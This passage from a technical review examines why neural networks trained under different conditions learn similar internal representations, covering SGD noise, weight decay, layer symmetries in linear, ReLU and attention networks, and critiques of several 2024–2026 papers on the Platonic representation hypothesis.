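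This follows from the whitening in the first layer. Let T = M2 M3, so that the first trained layer receives T x. White data stay white only under rotations, so whitening T x and whitening x give the same result up to a rotation. To see that the rest of the network cannot reintroduce T, define

X = W_1 T Σx^(1/2) and Y = Σε^(1/2) M1 W_D ... W_2.

As in the derivation of SGD's solution, Y X = V' = Σε^(1/2) V Σx^(1/2), and gradient balance makes X X^T proportional to Y^T Y. Apart from a scale factor, these conditions contain neither T nor M1, and they determine X up to a rotation. The hidden activity is

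h_1(x) = W_1 T x = X Σx^(-1/2) x,

so its kernel doesn't depend on the fixed matrices either, apart from its scale. The weights do, since W_1 = X Σx^(-1/2) T^(-1). The middle layers only rotate and rescale, which extends the result to all hidden layers.

For example, suppose that a second two-layer network receives the inputs of the running example with the difference direction multiplied by 9. The input variances become 9 and 81, and the layers must compute a map that is nine times weaker along the difference. The hidden variances along the sum and difference compare as follows:

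| | Original inputs | Transformed inputs | Score between the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient balance (SGD) | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 1 |
| Balanced layers (weight decay) | 4.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.63 |

The theorem is informative only if V has more than one non-zero singular value. With a single output, the hidden layers carry one signal under weight decay too, so two networks that compute the same output have proportional kernels anyway.

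Ziyin and Chuang interpret M2 as a linear approximation, around a typical input, of whatever nonlinear layers come first. They consider M1 easier to justify, because the last layers of trained networks often behave almost linearly. Requiring the matrices to be invertible is more restrictive, because it means that both networks receive the same information, but a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Vision and language models also usually have different training targets, whereas the two linear networks have the same labels.

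Ziyin and Chuang point out that none of the three conjectured causes produces the agreement here. All minima compute the same map, so they solve the same task and are equally simple as functions. The networks agree because SGD noise selects one kernel from the many that the rescaling symmetry allows. The theorem and the conjecture about simplicity even imply opposite effects of weight decay.

### What breaks the agreement

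With weight decay, the representations are no longer the same, because balanced layers transform the data gradually instead of whitening them in the first layer. If the inputs are scaled by t along one direction, the variance along that direction in layer i of D is multiplied by t^(2−2i/D). The effect shrinks with each layer but disappears only at the output.

Gradient flow has a different problem. The final kernels depend on the initial weights because the flow conserves the matrices K_i. In the section on gradient flow, one network started from large, white weights and the other from tiny ones, and their hidden layers had a score of 0.85 with each other on identical data. If all initial weights are tiny, networks of the same depth agree at corresponding layers when they receive identical inputs. But their layers are then balanced, so their representations differ when one network receives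 a transformed version of the other's inputs, as under weight decay.

Transforming the labels also changes the kernel. An input transformation cancels in V' because it changes Σx and V in opposite ways, but a label transformation changes Σε and V in the same way, so its effect is squared. If one network in the running example learns the second output in units a third as large, its labels and their noise both triple. The corresponding singular value of V' grows ninefold, and the ratio of the hidden variances changes from 3:2 to 1:6. The score between this network and the original is 0.68. The fixed matrix M1 has no such effect, because the network still compares its output with the original labels. Ziyin and Chuang describe the effect of label transformations as a prediction that nobody has yet confirmed.

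They also ask whether a training algorithm could make the representation independent of both inputs and labels. They suggest W_1 = Σx^(-1) as a layer with this property, but its kernel still changes when the inputs are transformed. The whitening matrix Σx^(-1/2) has the property, but SGD does not generally select it.

A network that stops at a saddle uses only some of the signal directions. In the running example, a network that has learned only the sum has a score of 0.83 with one that has learned both outputs. Two networks at different saddles can have a score of 0, if one has learned only the sum and the other only the difference. A layer that is too narrow has a similar effect. Ziyin and colleagues give the score in this case as the square root of a ratio, the sum of the squared singular values of V' that the narrow network keeps over the sum of all the squared singular values. This formula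 also gives 0.83 in the example. In general the formula is only approximate, because the missing signal becomes an error that depends on the input.

If the networks have private features, which only one of them receives, their representations no longer agree, because no invertible matrix can convert one network's inputs into the other's. If the labels depend on these features, each network has to use information that the other lacks. Ziyin and Chuang cite a finding that models trained on completely unrelated data don't align at all.

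Finally, the step size can prevent SGD from reaching the common solution. The transformation T leaves the hidden kernel unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss. In the example with the difference direction multiplied by 9, the trace of the Hessian at SGD's solution, computed for half the squared loss, rises from 63 to 190. If the transformation is uneven enough, the solution becomes too sharp to be stable at the given step size, and SGD has to settle at a different one. SGD may then reach the common representation in one network but not in the other.

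### Experiments on digits, synthetic data and vision transformers

Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST, with 128 units in each hidden layer. One pair was linear, and the other used tanh, an activation function that smoothly squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1. The second network of each pair received the images multiplied by a random Gaussian matrix. They report perfect alignment for every pair of layers after five epochs, measured as the cosine between kernels on test images. The layers were much less aligned with the input images, so they don't agree simply because they copy the input.

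The outcome matches the theorem, but the training differed from what the theorem assumes. The networks were trained using Adam with a step size of 10^(−4). Adam adjusts the step size for each weight, whereas the theorem assumes SGD with a single step size. The modified loss therefore penalises some gradients more than others, and even rotating a hidden layer can change it. Training also lasted only five epochs, which is little time for the slow drift along the minima, so something faster may have aligned the layers. Layers near the output would also align under weight decay, because their kernels approach that of the outputs, so the first hidden layers are the more demanding test.

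In a second set of experiments, Ziyin and colleagues examined the cause more directly. They trained pairs of two-layer student networks, either linear or ReLU, with 100 hidden units on random inputs labelled by a ReLU teacher network. One student in each pair again received transformed inputs. They used both SGD, with a step size of 0.05, and Adam, and varied the batch size and the weight decay. With either optimiser, the alignment did not depend on the batch size but disappeared under strong weight decay. In the ReLU runs with SGD and no weight decay, the rise in alignment during training was more closely related to the fall in gradient fluctuation than to the loss.

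This fits the theory better than it fits an explanation based on simplicity, though strong weight decay also shrinks the map, which the theorem for vanishing decay doesn't cover. A more precise test would combine the two settings, since a larger batch should reduce the alignment with weight decay and make no difference without it.

For the third comparison, Ziyin and colleagues used vision transformers pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. These models process an image as a sequence of patches. They compared a model of 86 million parameters with one of about 300 million, and a model of 304 million with one of 633 million. CKA on 300 images was clearly positive between layers of the same model and between layers of different models. It was slightly higher within a model, and higher for later layers than for the first ones.

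These positive values are hard to interpret because CKA is also positive for unrelated representations when there are few examples. For two independent sets of white Gaussian vectors with d components, measured on n examples, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 300 images and the 768 components of the smallest model, this is 0.72. Real activities are far from white, so the bias is probably smaller, but the comparison needs a baseline. The comparison also doesn't test whether different forms of the data matter, because the models had learned the same task from the same dataset.

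### What converges in practical models

Ziyin and Chuang write that the alignment of real models is around 0.2 and attribute this to CKA measurements by Huh and colleagues. But the highest score that Huh and colleagues report between language and vision models is 0.16, and it is a mutual nearest-neighbour score, not a CKA score. Huh and colleagues leave open whether it indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. Ziyin and colleagues propose to treat perfect alignment as the default and explain departures from it, but a score of 0.16 leaves a large departure to explain.

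In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined whether alignment really grows with model size. Wider representations raise CKA by chance, as noted above. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so reporting only the best-matching pair, as studies often do, also raises the score by chance. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the examples of one model, repeated the whole comparison many times and rescaled the original score so that zero corresponds to what shuffling produces.

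They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which examples are close to one another, but not on overall geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two distinctions, because the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global score that ignores distances, the share of links that the minimum spanning trees of two representations have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all examples. This share also grew with model capability after the correction. When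 common links or neighbours counted only if their distances were similar in both representations, the alignment weakened and the trend flattened. This evidence suggests that models increasingly agree on which examples are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such criteria as a lattice, with stricter criteria higher up. The original hypothesis is about convergence at the top, but the evidence for it, neighbour overlap, is near the bottom. The linear theorem also belongs at the top, because proportional kernels imply equal distances up to a common factor. The measurements on real models support much less, since they are compatible with a weak version of the same mechanism but also with mechanisms that never equalise distances.

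### Rival explanations

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trace the similarity to the data. In their model, each object has a few attributes, and its representation is a weighted sum of one vector per attribute, plus noise. An object has the same attributes for every network, but the vectors, weights and noise differ between networks. Objects that share many attributes are close together in any sufficiently good representation, but their exact distances depend on the weights, which would explain why models agree on neighbours but not on distances.

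They tested this on 30 representations from text, image and multimodal models. They extracted likely attributes with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activity vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features usually agreed better between models than the original vectors did, especially between images and text. Subtracting each model's mean activity and normalising the result also improved agreement for all pairs. For English words, text models agreed more on more frequent words. Their disagreement fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of word frequency, as it would if the differences came from sampling error.

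Bangachev and colleagues consider linear networks too simple to explain such results. They object that if all hidden layers are the same up to rotation and scale, the network is equivalent to one with a single layer. This describes the theorem fairly, and the vision transformers, whose first layers were less aligned than later ones, do not fit the theorem well. They also doubt the argument from pointwise mutual information, because a representation with a few thousand dimensions can match that kernel only if the kernel is approximately low-rank, and they know of no evidence that it is.

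Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, emphasise limited data instead. They study two-layer linear networks with one output that learn from separate samples of the same noisy process, by full-batch gradient descent from small initial weights. Let α be the number of examples per input dimension and SNR the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise. The correlation between the signals in the two hidden layers is then

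SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1,

α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

With SNR = 5 it is 0.98 at α = 10, 0.33 at α = 1.1 and 0.36 at α = 0.5. It is zero at α = 1, where the networks have just enough weights to fit every label exactly, including its noise, and some input directions vary so little in the sample that fitting the noise requires very large weights.

Umar and Laio found a similar dip in alignment in ReLU networks and in convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, although the alignment did not fall to zero. Less noise improved alignment at every sample size. The most closely aligned networks were not always those that generalised best, which weakens the idea that models learn similar representations because they perform well.

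This account complements the linear theorem more than it contradicts it. Umar and Laio's networks learn different representations because they learn different end-to-end maps from limited data. With one output, each map determines the network's hidden kernel up to scale. The agreement theorem assumes that both networks have found the true map V and concerns how they factorise it.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that two networks, linear or not, learn the same representation under certain conditions. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar representations to two related inputs, called a positive pair, while another term in the objective prevents it from giving every input the same representation. Suppose that each image and each text fully determines a state of the world, and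 that positive pairs connect the same states in both. Training on images and training on text are then the same problem in different coordinates. If the solution to that problem is unique up to rotation, the two networks must learn the same representation up to rotation.

Balestriero and LeCun prove this uniqueness when the objective forces the representation to be white, under a condition on how the positive pairs connect the states. They call the linear-network theorem the closest earlier proof they know of. In both cases, whitening makes the result independent of the form of the input, but in a JEPA the objective imposes whitening, so the proof needs neither label noise nor SGD. If the positive pairs differ between images and texts, the two representations can differ by at most an amount that depends on the mismatch.

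The best positive pairs in this theory are two descriptions of the same scene. Two altered versions of one caption are worse, because they also share its choice of words. Language models that predict the next token also use worse pairs, since they pair the beginning of a document with its continuation. In experiments with texts from web images, a text JEPA needed 21.6 million samples to reach a nearest-neighbour score of 0.109 with the vision model DINOv2, while next-token prediction needed 900 million to reach 0.111. With 900 million samples, a JEPA with 109 million parameters reached 0.184, compared with 0.154 for the much larger language model Qwen2.5-72B. Even the best score is far from the perfect agreement in the theorem.

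### Observations that would separate the accounts

Several of these mechanisms could operate together, so the useful experiments are those for which they predict different changes, such as varying the label noise. In Umar and Laio's formula, agreement is full at any noise level above zero if there are unlimited fresh examples, and with limited data it always improves as the noise decreases. The SGD account requires some noise, because without it the drift that removes the influence of the initial weights stops at the minimum. One could train linear networks with several outputs from different, large initial weights and reduce the label noise to zero. If the SGD account is right, their agreement should get worse.

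Changing the units of a single output would test the formula for the kernel. The SGD account predicts the direction and size of the resulting change, as in the example with a score of 0.68. The object–attribute model could also be consistent with a change, because it allows training to alter an attribute's weight, but it doesn't predict the size. Transforming the inputs by an invertible matrix is a less informative test, because several accounts predict that it makes no difference.

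The SGD account predicts that stronger weight decay or larger batches will reduce agreement, even if the networks still compute the same map. If the preference for simple solutions drives convergence, stronger weight decay should increase agreement or leave it unchanged. The two-layer experiments support the SGD account on this point, but nobody has reported the same test on large models with a score corrected for width and depth.

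Two existing results limit what the SGD account can explain alone. Balestriero and LeCun kept the texts and encoders the same and changed only the positive pairs, and the alignment changed substantially. The linear theorem also does not account for the effect of word frequency, because in the theorem agreement holds equally for every input. Explaining that effect requires adding errors from limited data, as Umar and Laio do, and as Bangachev and colleagues do.

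## What carries over to nonlinear networks

The results for deep linear networks rely on the rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a hidden layer's output by an invertible matrix C does not change the function the network computes, as long as C^(-1) undoes the change before the next layer. With an activation function between the two layers, this fails for most choices of C, and the choices that still work determine which balance conditions hold.

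### One factor per ReLU unit, a full matrix in attention

ReLU layers only allow units to be reordered and rescaled, each by a positive factor, because mixing units can destroy information. For example, two ReLU units that receive (1, −1) output (1, 0). Multiplying their inputs by the matrix C = [1 1; 0 1] gives (0, −1), so the units output (0, 0) and no later layer can recover the signal.

Tokens in a transformer exchange information through attention layers, which contain pairs of matrices with no activation function between them. Each attention head multiplies one token's vector by a matrix Q to get a query q, and another token's vector by a matrix K to get a key k. The score k^T q determines how much the first token draws on the second. Replacing Q with CQ and K with (C^(-1))^T K leaves every score unchanged. With the same C, the query (1, −1) becomes (0, −1) and the key (2, 1) becomes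 (2, −1), and the score is 1 both times.

The following table sorts common connections by the changes they allow:

| Connection | Changes that leave the output the same | What SGD noise balances |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers, or query and key matrices of one head | any invertible matrix | the full matrices of gradient noise |
| ReLU units | a positive factor per unit | incoming and outgoing gradient noise of each unit |
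| Query and key with rotary position encoding | a factor and a rotation per pair of coordinates | total gradient noise of each pair |
| Query and key normalised to fixed length | a separate factor for each matrix, and a common rotation | nothing between the matrices |
| Tanh units | sign changes and reordering only | nothing exactly |

### Balance without matching directions

For ReLU units, the compromise between gradient balance and norm balance survives only as a condition on squared norms. Ziyin and colleagues prove in *Neural Thermodynamics* that, at every local minimum of the modified loss with weight decay λ,

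η (E||g_in||² − E||g_out||²) = 4λ (||w_in||² − ||w_out||²)

for each unit, where w_in and w_out are its incoming and outgoing weights and g_in and g_out their gradients. Summing over the units gives the same relation for neighbouring layers. Without weight decay, every layer has equal total gradient noise. Without noise, every layer has equal norm.

Neither condition makes the singular vectors match. Take the layers

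W_1 = [1 0; 0.6 0.8], W_2 = [1 −0.6; 0 0.8].

Both hidden units have incoming and outgoing weight vectors that each have norm 1, so rescaling them cannot reduce the total squared norm, which is 4. But the first layer's strongest output direction, (1, 1)/√2, is the second layer's weakest input direction. In a linear network, weight decay would remove this mismatch, because the product of the layers is 0.8 times a rotation, which balanced layers can compute with a total squared norm of 3.2.

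Equal noise in all layers also depends on how ReLU scales. If the activation function instead raises its input to the power d, multiplying the incoming weights by c keeps the network's output unchanged only if the outgoing weights are divided by c^d. Ziyin and colleagues show that the squared gradient norms of neighbouring layers then differ by a factor of d. For d = 2, those of the first and last of ten layers would differ by a factor of 2^9 = 512.

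### Queries and keys meet in the middle

For attention, Ziyin and colleagues obtain the full matrix condition. Let G be the minibatch gradient with respect to the product K^T Q. Without weight decay, SGD noise favours

Q E[G^T G] Q^T = K E[G G^T] K^T,

whereas weight decay alone gives QQ^T = KK^T.

A model with a single score per example shows the difference. It must learn the score x^T z from noisy labels, with keys Kx and queries Qz, where x and z are independent and have covariances diag(4, 1) and the identity. Weight decay makes K and Q the identity, up to a common rotation, so the key variances have the ratio 4:1 and the query variances 1:1. The gradient condition instead gives K = diag(0.89, 1.26) and Q = diag(1.12, 0.80), so keys and queries both have variances in the ratio 2:1, the geometric mean of the two input ratios. The key matrix thus whitens its input halfway, as the first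 layer of a linear network does in the corresponding example.

This condition holds for each head separately. A head's value and output matrices have the same full symmetry, because attention only averages the value vectors before the output matrix acts on them.

Some position encodings reduce the query–key symmetry. Adding position vectors to the inputs, or fixed position-dependent numbers to the scores, preserves the symmetry because neither inserts anything between the query and key matrices. Rotary encoding inserts a rotation between them, turning each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. C must commute with all these rotations, so it can only scale each pair by one factor and rotate it by one angle. For a head with 64 coordinates, this reduces the number of independent balance equations from 2,080 to 32.

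Normalising every query and key to a fixed length removes even these. The scores then depend only on angles, so C must be a rotation or reflection up to scale, and such changes don't affect the gradient balance between Q and K. Rescaling individual coordinates by learned factors after the normalisation would generally break the common rotation as well.

But Q and K can now each change in size without any effect on the scores. The gradient g is therefore perpendicular to the weights θ of each matrix, and by Pythagoras's theorem a step of size η changes their squared norm to

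||θ||² + η² ||g||².

Without weight decay, the norm can only grow. Weight decay shrinks it, and the two effects cancel on average when η E||g||² = 4λ||θ||². In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin and colleagues observed the growth in two small tanh networks that divide their weights by the norm. The total norm rose steadily under SGD but stayed constant under gradient descent.

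### Tests of gradient balance

In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST images using SGD for 10,000 steps, with a step size of 0.01 and batches of 200. The labels came from a random ReLU teacher network, with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. The differences in gradient noise between the layers and between the two sides of each hidden unit shrank as the gradient fluctuation fell. The loss showed no such relationship with these differences. Both kinds of difference approached zero in ReLU versions of the four-layer linear networks described earlier.

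The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because it uses absolute differences. The difference between two amounts of noise cannot exceed their sum, so it tends to shrink whenever the total gradient noise shrinks. Dividing the difference by the sum would show whether the two amounts had become more equal or only smaller.

The attention test has the same limitation. Its model computes

y = (x^T U V x) w^T x

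from a single vector x, with a hidden dimension of 256 and no weight decay. The difference between the two matrices of gradient noise approached zero and again followed the gradient fluctuation rather than the loss. This tests the symmetry of the product UV. It doesn't test attention as language models use it, with many tokens, position encodings and a softmax, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

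The tanh comparison, from the paper on parameter symmetry, is more surprising because tanh units have no continuous symmetry. Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer network for 10,000 steps to copy 40 white inputs from noisy labels, with noise variance 5 on the first output and 1 on the others. A linear network would give the first signal √5, or about 2.2, times the hidden variance of the others. They compared the two sides of the balance condition for linear networks, which are the covariance of the hidden signals and the covariance of the backpropagated label noise. The two matrices looked alike after SGD but not after gradient descent. They also looked alike after SGD with ReLU, leaky ReLU and swish units.

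An approximate symmetry can explain the tanh result. For small inputs tanh is nearly linear: it differs from a straight line by 3% at 0.3 and by 24% at 1. Copying is a linear task, which favours staying in this range. Ziyin and colleagues analyse a loss with a symmetric part and a part that breaks the symmetry. If the second part is small, SGD still approaches the balance point, with a correction proportional to the size of that part. If it is large, SGD stays near a minimum of the loss, and the noise shifts it only by an amount proportional to η/B. The tanh result may therefore not extend to tasks that need strongly curved activations. The matrices were also compared only by eye, without a similarity score.

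### Singular vectors in larger networks

Given this sorting by symmetry, singular vectors in ordinary architectures should match more readily between queries and keys than between layers separated by an activation function. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tests this on an image classifier (VGG-16 on CIFAR-10), an image generator (a UNet on MNIST), a speech recogniser (an LSTM on LibriSpeech) and a transformer language model trained on Wikitext-103. For each pair of neighbouring matrices, Yunis measured how closely the ten strongest output directions of the first matched the corresponding input directions of the second.

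The layers were not aligned at the start. A weak match between the strongest directions appeared early in training and later became more diffuse. The transformer was an exception, with a recurring band of higher alignment at the query–key pairs, which Yunis attributes to the lack of a nonlinearity between them. Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank of the matrices in all four networks, but it aligned neighbouring layers closely only in the transformer with the strongest decay.

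This supports the sorting by symmetry, but we can't tell from it whether noise or weight decay aligned the queries and keys. Norm balance forces their singular vectors to match, while gradient balance does so only when the relevant covariances have suitable axes. Yunis also trained the transformer with AdamW rather than plain SGD, so the theory applies only loosely.

Symmetry is a possible cause of alignment, but the data must also have an influence. In another experiment, Yunis found that neighbouring layers aligned when a network learned the true labels of its training data but not when it learned random labels, even though the activation functions were the same.

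### The canonical representation hypothesis

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose relations that do not depend on a symmetry between two weight matrices. They consider a single layer that turns its input a into b = Wa, with any nonlinear computation before and after it. Three matrices describe the output side: the average Φ_b of bb^T, the average Ψ_b of the same product for the gradient with respect to b, and WW^T. The input side has the corresponding matrices Φ_a, Ψ_a and W^T W. The canonical representation hypothesis is that training makes the matrices on each side proportional:

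Φ_b ∝ Ψ_b ∝ WW^T and Φ_a ∝ Ψ_a ∝ W^T W.

The three pairs on each side give six relations, which together imply that W is a scaled isometry. Since Φ_b = W Φ_a W^T, the relation Φ_a ∝ W^T W implies Φ_b ∝ (WW^T)². But Φ_b ∝ WW^T also holds, so all non-zero singular values of W must be equal.

In every middle layer of a deep linear network, SGD's solution satisfies two of the six relations exactly, because the activity is proportional to the returning gradient noise on both sides of the layer. These two relations alone make the middle layers scaled isometries. The other four hold only if the singular values of V' are equal, because otherwise the hidden activity has unequal variances while WW^T has the same eigenvalue in every direction in use.

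The argument for the hypothesis is that gradient noise expands the representation and weight decay contracts it, so the two must balance at the end of training. However, the full proof requires the average changes in W, WW^T and W^T W all to be zero, and these conditions are hard to meet together. If the average update ΔW is zero, WW^T changes on average by E[ΔW ΔW^T], which is zero only if every update is zero. With one example per step, each update is a rank-one matrix minus a multiple of W, so W would have to have rank one for every update to be zero. Ziyin and colleagues regard this conflict as the main reason the relations fail in practice, especially in early layers, where updates have high rank. If W is not at a local minimum, their theorem shows only that Φ_b is a weighted sum of WW^T and Ψ_b.

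They test the relations by correlating the entries of two matrices, after normalising the activations and gradients and subtracting their means. A correlation of 1 means the matrices are proportional, up to a constant added to every entry.

| Network and training | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 classifier, CIFAR-10, SGD, 200 epochs | six relations in the two fully connected layers | scores above 0.7 early in training, then rising |
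| ReLU network with five hidden layers, teacher labels, SGD, 100,000 steps | six relations in the hidden layers | all strong with large weight decay, at least one per side with small weight decay |
| ResNet-18 with self-supervised training, CIFAR images, 1,000 epochs | activations against gradients | strong in fully connected layers, weaker in convolutional ones |
| Six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, OpenWebText, Adam, 100,000 steps | activations against gradients at the outputs of the attention heads | higher than between heads or between the start and later training |

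The score for the image classifier's output layer is less informative than the transformer result. Both the activation and gradient matrices in that layer became nearly proportional to the identity, but this is likely anyway with ten equally frequent classes. The transformer result has a better control, because random low-rank covariances of similar size scored about 0.14, well below the trained heads.

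The relations hold better in later layers than in earlier ones, and better in layers of lower rank than in those of higher rank. With small weight decay, the relations that hold best are those in which the theory requires the matrices to differ least in size. Larger batches worsened the alignment in early layers and improved it in later ones. The proof also assumes that activations have nearly the same norm for every example. In one network, a plot of activation against gradient covariances split into three branches instead of one, which suggests that this assumption was false.

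When only one relation holds on each side, the theory predicts power laws. For example, if Φ_a ∝ W^T W and Φ_b ∝ Ψ_b, then Ψ_a ∝ (W^T W)³, so its eigenvalues are proportional to the cubes of those of Φ_a. In the transformer, the eigenvalues of the activation matrix were proportional to about the third power of those of the gradient matrix in the first layer, the second power in the second layer and the first power in all later layers. Only the later layers therefore match the linear solution, in which the two matrices are proportional.

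In deep linear networks, weight decay moves SGD's solution away from gradient balance, but in the experiments on fully connected nonlinear networks, stronger weight decay always improved alignment. Low rank could reconcile these findings. If strong decay leaves a single direction in use and neighbouring layers share it, all six relations hold automatically. Ziyin and colleagues prove, under an additional assumption about the gradients, that neural collapse likewise satisfies these relations in a classifier that fits its data perfectly.

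### Whether middle layers do little

The claim that only the first and last layers process information is true of SGD's linear solution, but a linear network never needs more than one matrix. Its middle layers are redundant before training begins. This is not so in nonlinear networks. For example, two ReLU units can compute

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each repetition folds the interval again and doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, produce 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units, because each adds at most one bend. Every middle layer is essential here.

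Whether trained networks use their middle layers this way is an empirical question. In experiments on fully connected networks, Ziyin and colleagues found that once one layer was almost perfectly aligned, all later layers were too. They compare this with the tunnel effect that Masarczyk and colleagues described in deep image classifiers. There, the early layers make the classes linearly separable and the later ones mainly compress the resulting representation. Both findings suggest that a network can have more layers than its task needs. But in these networks several layers prepare the representation before the surplus layers begin, whereas in the linear solution the first layer does this alone.

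Another measurement suggests gradual processing. Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, measured how much of the variation in the labels lies along the strongest directions of a hidden representation. They trained networks to predict the position of CT scan slices and to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Training increased this alignment with the labels for various depths, widths and optimisers, and the alignment was higher in layers closer to the output. Each task had a single output, so the hidden layers of a linear network would all carry the same signal and have the same alignment. The rise towards the output shows that the hidden layers of these networks were not interchangeable.

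The power laws in the six-layer transformer language model suggest that the first two layers differ from the rest. They don't show that the later layers are redundant, since a layer with proportional activations and gradients can still do useful computation. In Yunis's experiments, all four networks kept close to their original performance when the weaker half of the singular values was removed from every matrix except the last, but not when the stronger half was removed. Many directions within a layer are therefore dispensable, but this gives little evidence about whether a whole layer is.

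Deleting whole layers would test redundancy more directly, but it would not test the linear prediction. A middle layer in the linear solution generally rotates its input, and the next layer needs that rotation, so deleting the layer would ruin the output even though the layer adds no information. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so it is easy to delete if that result is small. If a transformer still works well without a layer, that layer has a small effect, but it may not be one that only rotates and rescales its input.

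### ReLU networks that remember their start

In deep linear networks with label noise, SGD gradually erases the influence of the initial weights on the representation kernel. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) prove that part of this influence can persist in a ReLU network. Their two-layer network learns a linear function β θ^T x of Gaussian inputs, where θ is a unit vector. Starting from very small weights, SGD trains both layers on one example at a time from a fixed dataset without label noise.

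Two ReLU units with opposite directions can compute a linear function, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. Four or more units can do so in infinitely many ways. For example, x1 + x2 can come from one pair along (1, 1), or from two pairs that compute x1 and x2 separately. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that small-initialisation SGD brings every unit close to θ or −θ, depending on the sign of its output weight. The units turn while they are still too small to affect the output, and then grow while keeping their direction.

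The start determines how the units with the same sign divide the work. If unit j has output weight a_j and input weights w_j, its share is proportional to the square of

|a_j| + s_j θ^T w_j

at initialisation, where s_j is the sign of a_j. Suppose that two units of the same sign start with |a_j| = ||w_j|| = 1 in some small unit, one pointing towards its final direction and the other perpendicular to it. Their values are 2 and 1, so they end with 80% and 20% of the work. In 60 runs with 20 inputs and 4, 16 or 64 units, the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and observed shares was at least 0.948 at every width.

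This appears to contradict the linear results, but three assumptions differ:

- There is no label noise, so SGD stops drifting once the network fits the data exactly.
- The theorem covers training only until the network fits the function closely, and the required steps are so small that the sampling noise averages out. The mechanism is that of ordinary gradient descent from a small start.
- The rescaling symmetry of ReLU balances a_j against w_j within each unit. It doesn't determine how different units divide the work.

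The result is also compatible with different runs learning a common representation, if that means having nearly the same kernel. When several units point in the same direction, their contribution to the inner product of two hidden activity vectors depends on their weights only through the sum of their squared input weight norms. Small initial weights make the size of each unit's output weight, |a_j|, nearly equal to its input weight norm, ||w_j||, so fitting the function nearly fixes this sum. Two runs that divide the sum differently among the units therefore have nearly the same kernel.

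Label noise would probably not remove the dependence on the start either. With d inputs, independent label noise and enough data that the network cannot fit the noise, the gradient fluctuation at an exact fit is proportional to

Σ_j (||w_j||² + d a_j²).

For a given product |a_j| ||w_j||, each term is smallest when ||w_j|| = √d |a_j|. The sum is then proportional to the total of these products, which Tsikouras and colleagues prove is smallest exactly when every active unit points along θ or −θ according to its sign. To first order in the step size, SGD noise thus biases training towards the same directions as a small start, and it also leaves the shares undetermined. The ratio between the layers is different. With 20 inputs, the norm of a unit's input weights should end up about 4.5 times as large as its output weight, whereas a small start without label noise makes them equal.

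Large initial weights would give a clearer test. If a network starts at an exact fit with units pointing in directions other than θ and −θ, SGD stays there when the labels are clean. With noisy labels, the modified loss predicts that the units will slowly turn towards θ and −θ. Tsikouras and colleagues leave larger initialisations as an open problem.
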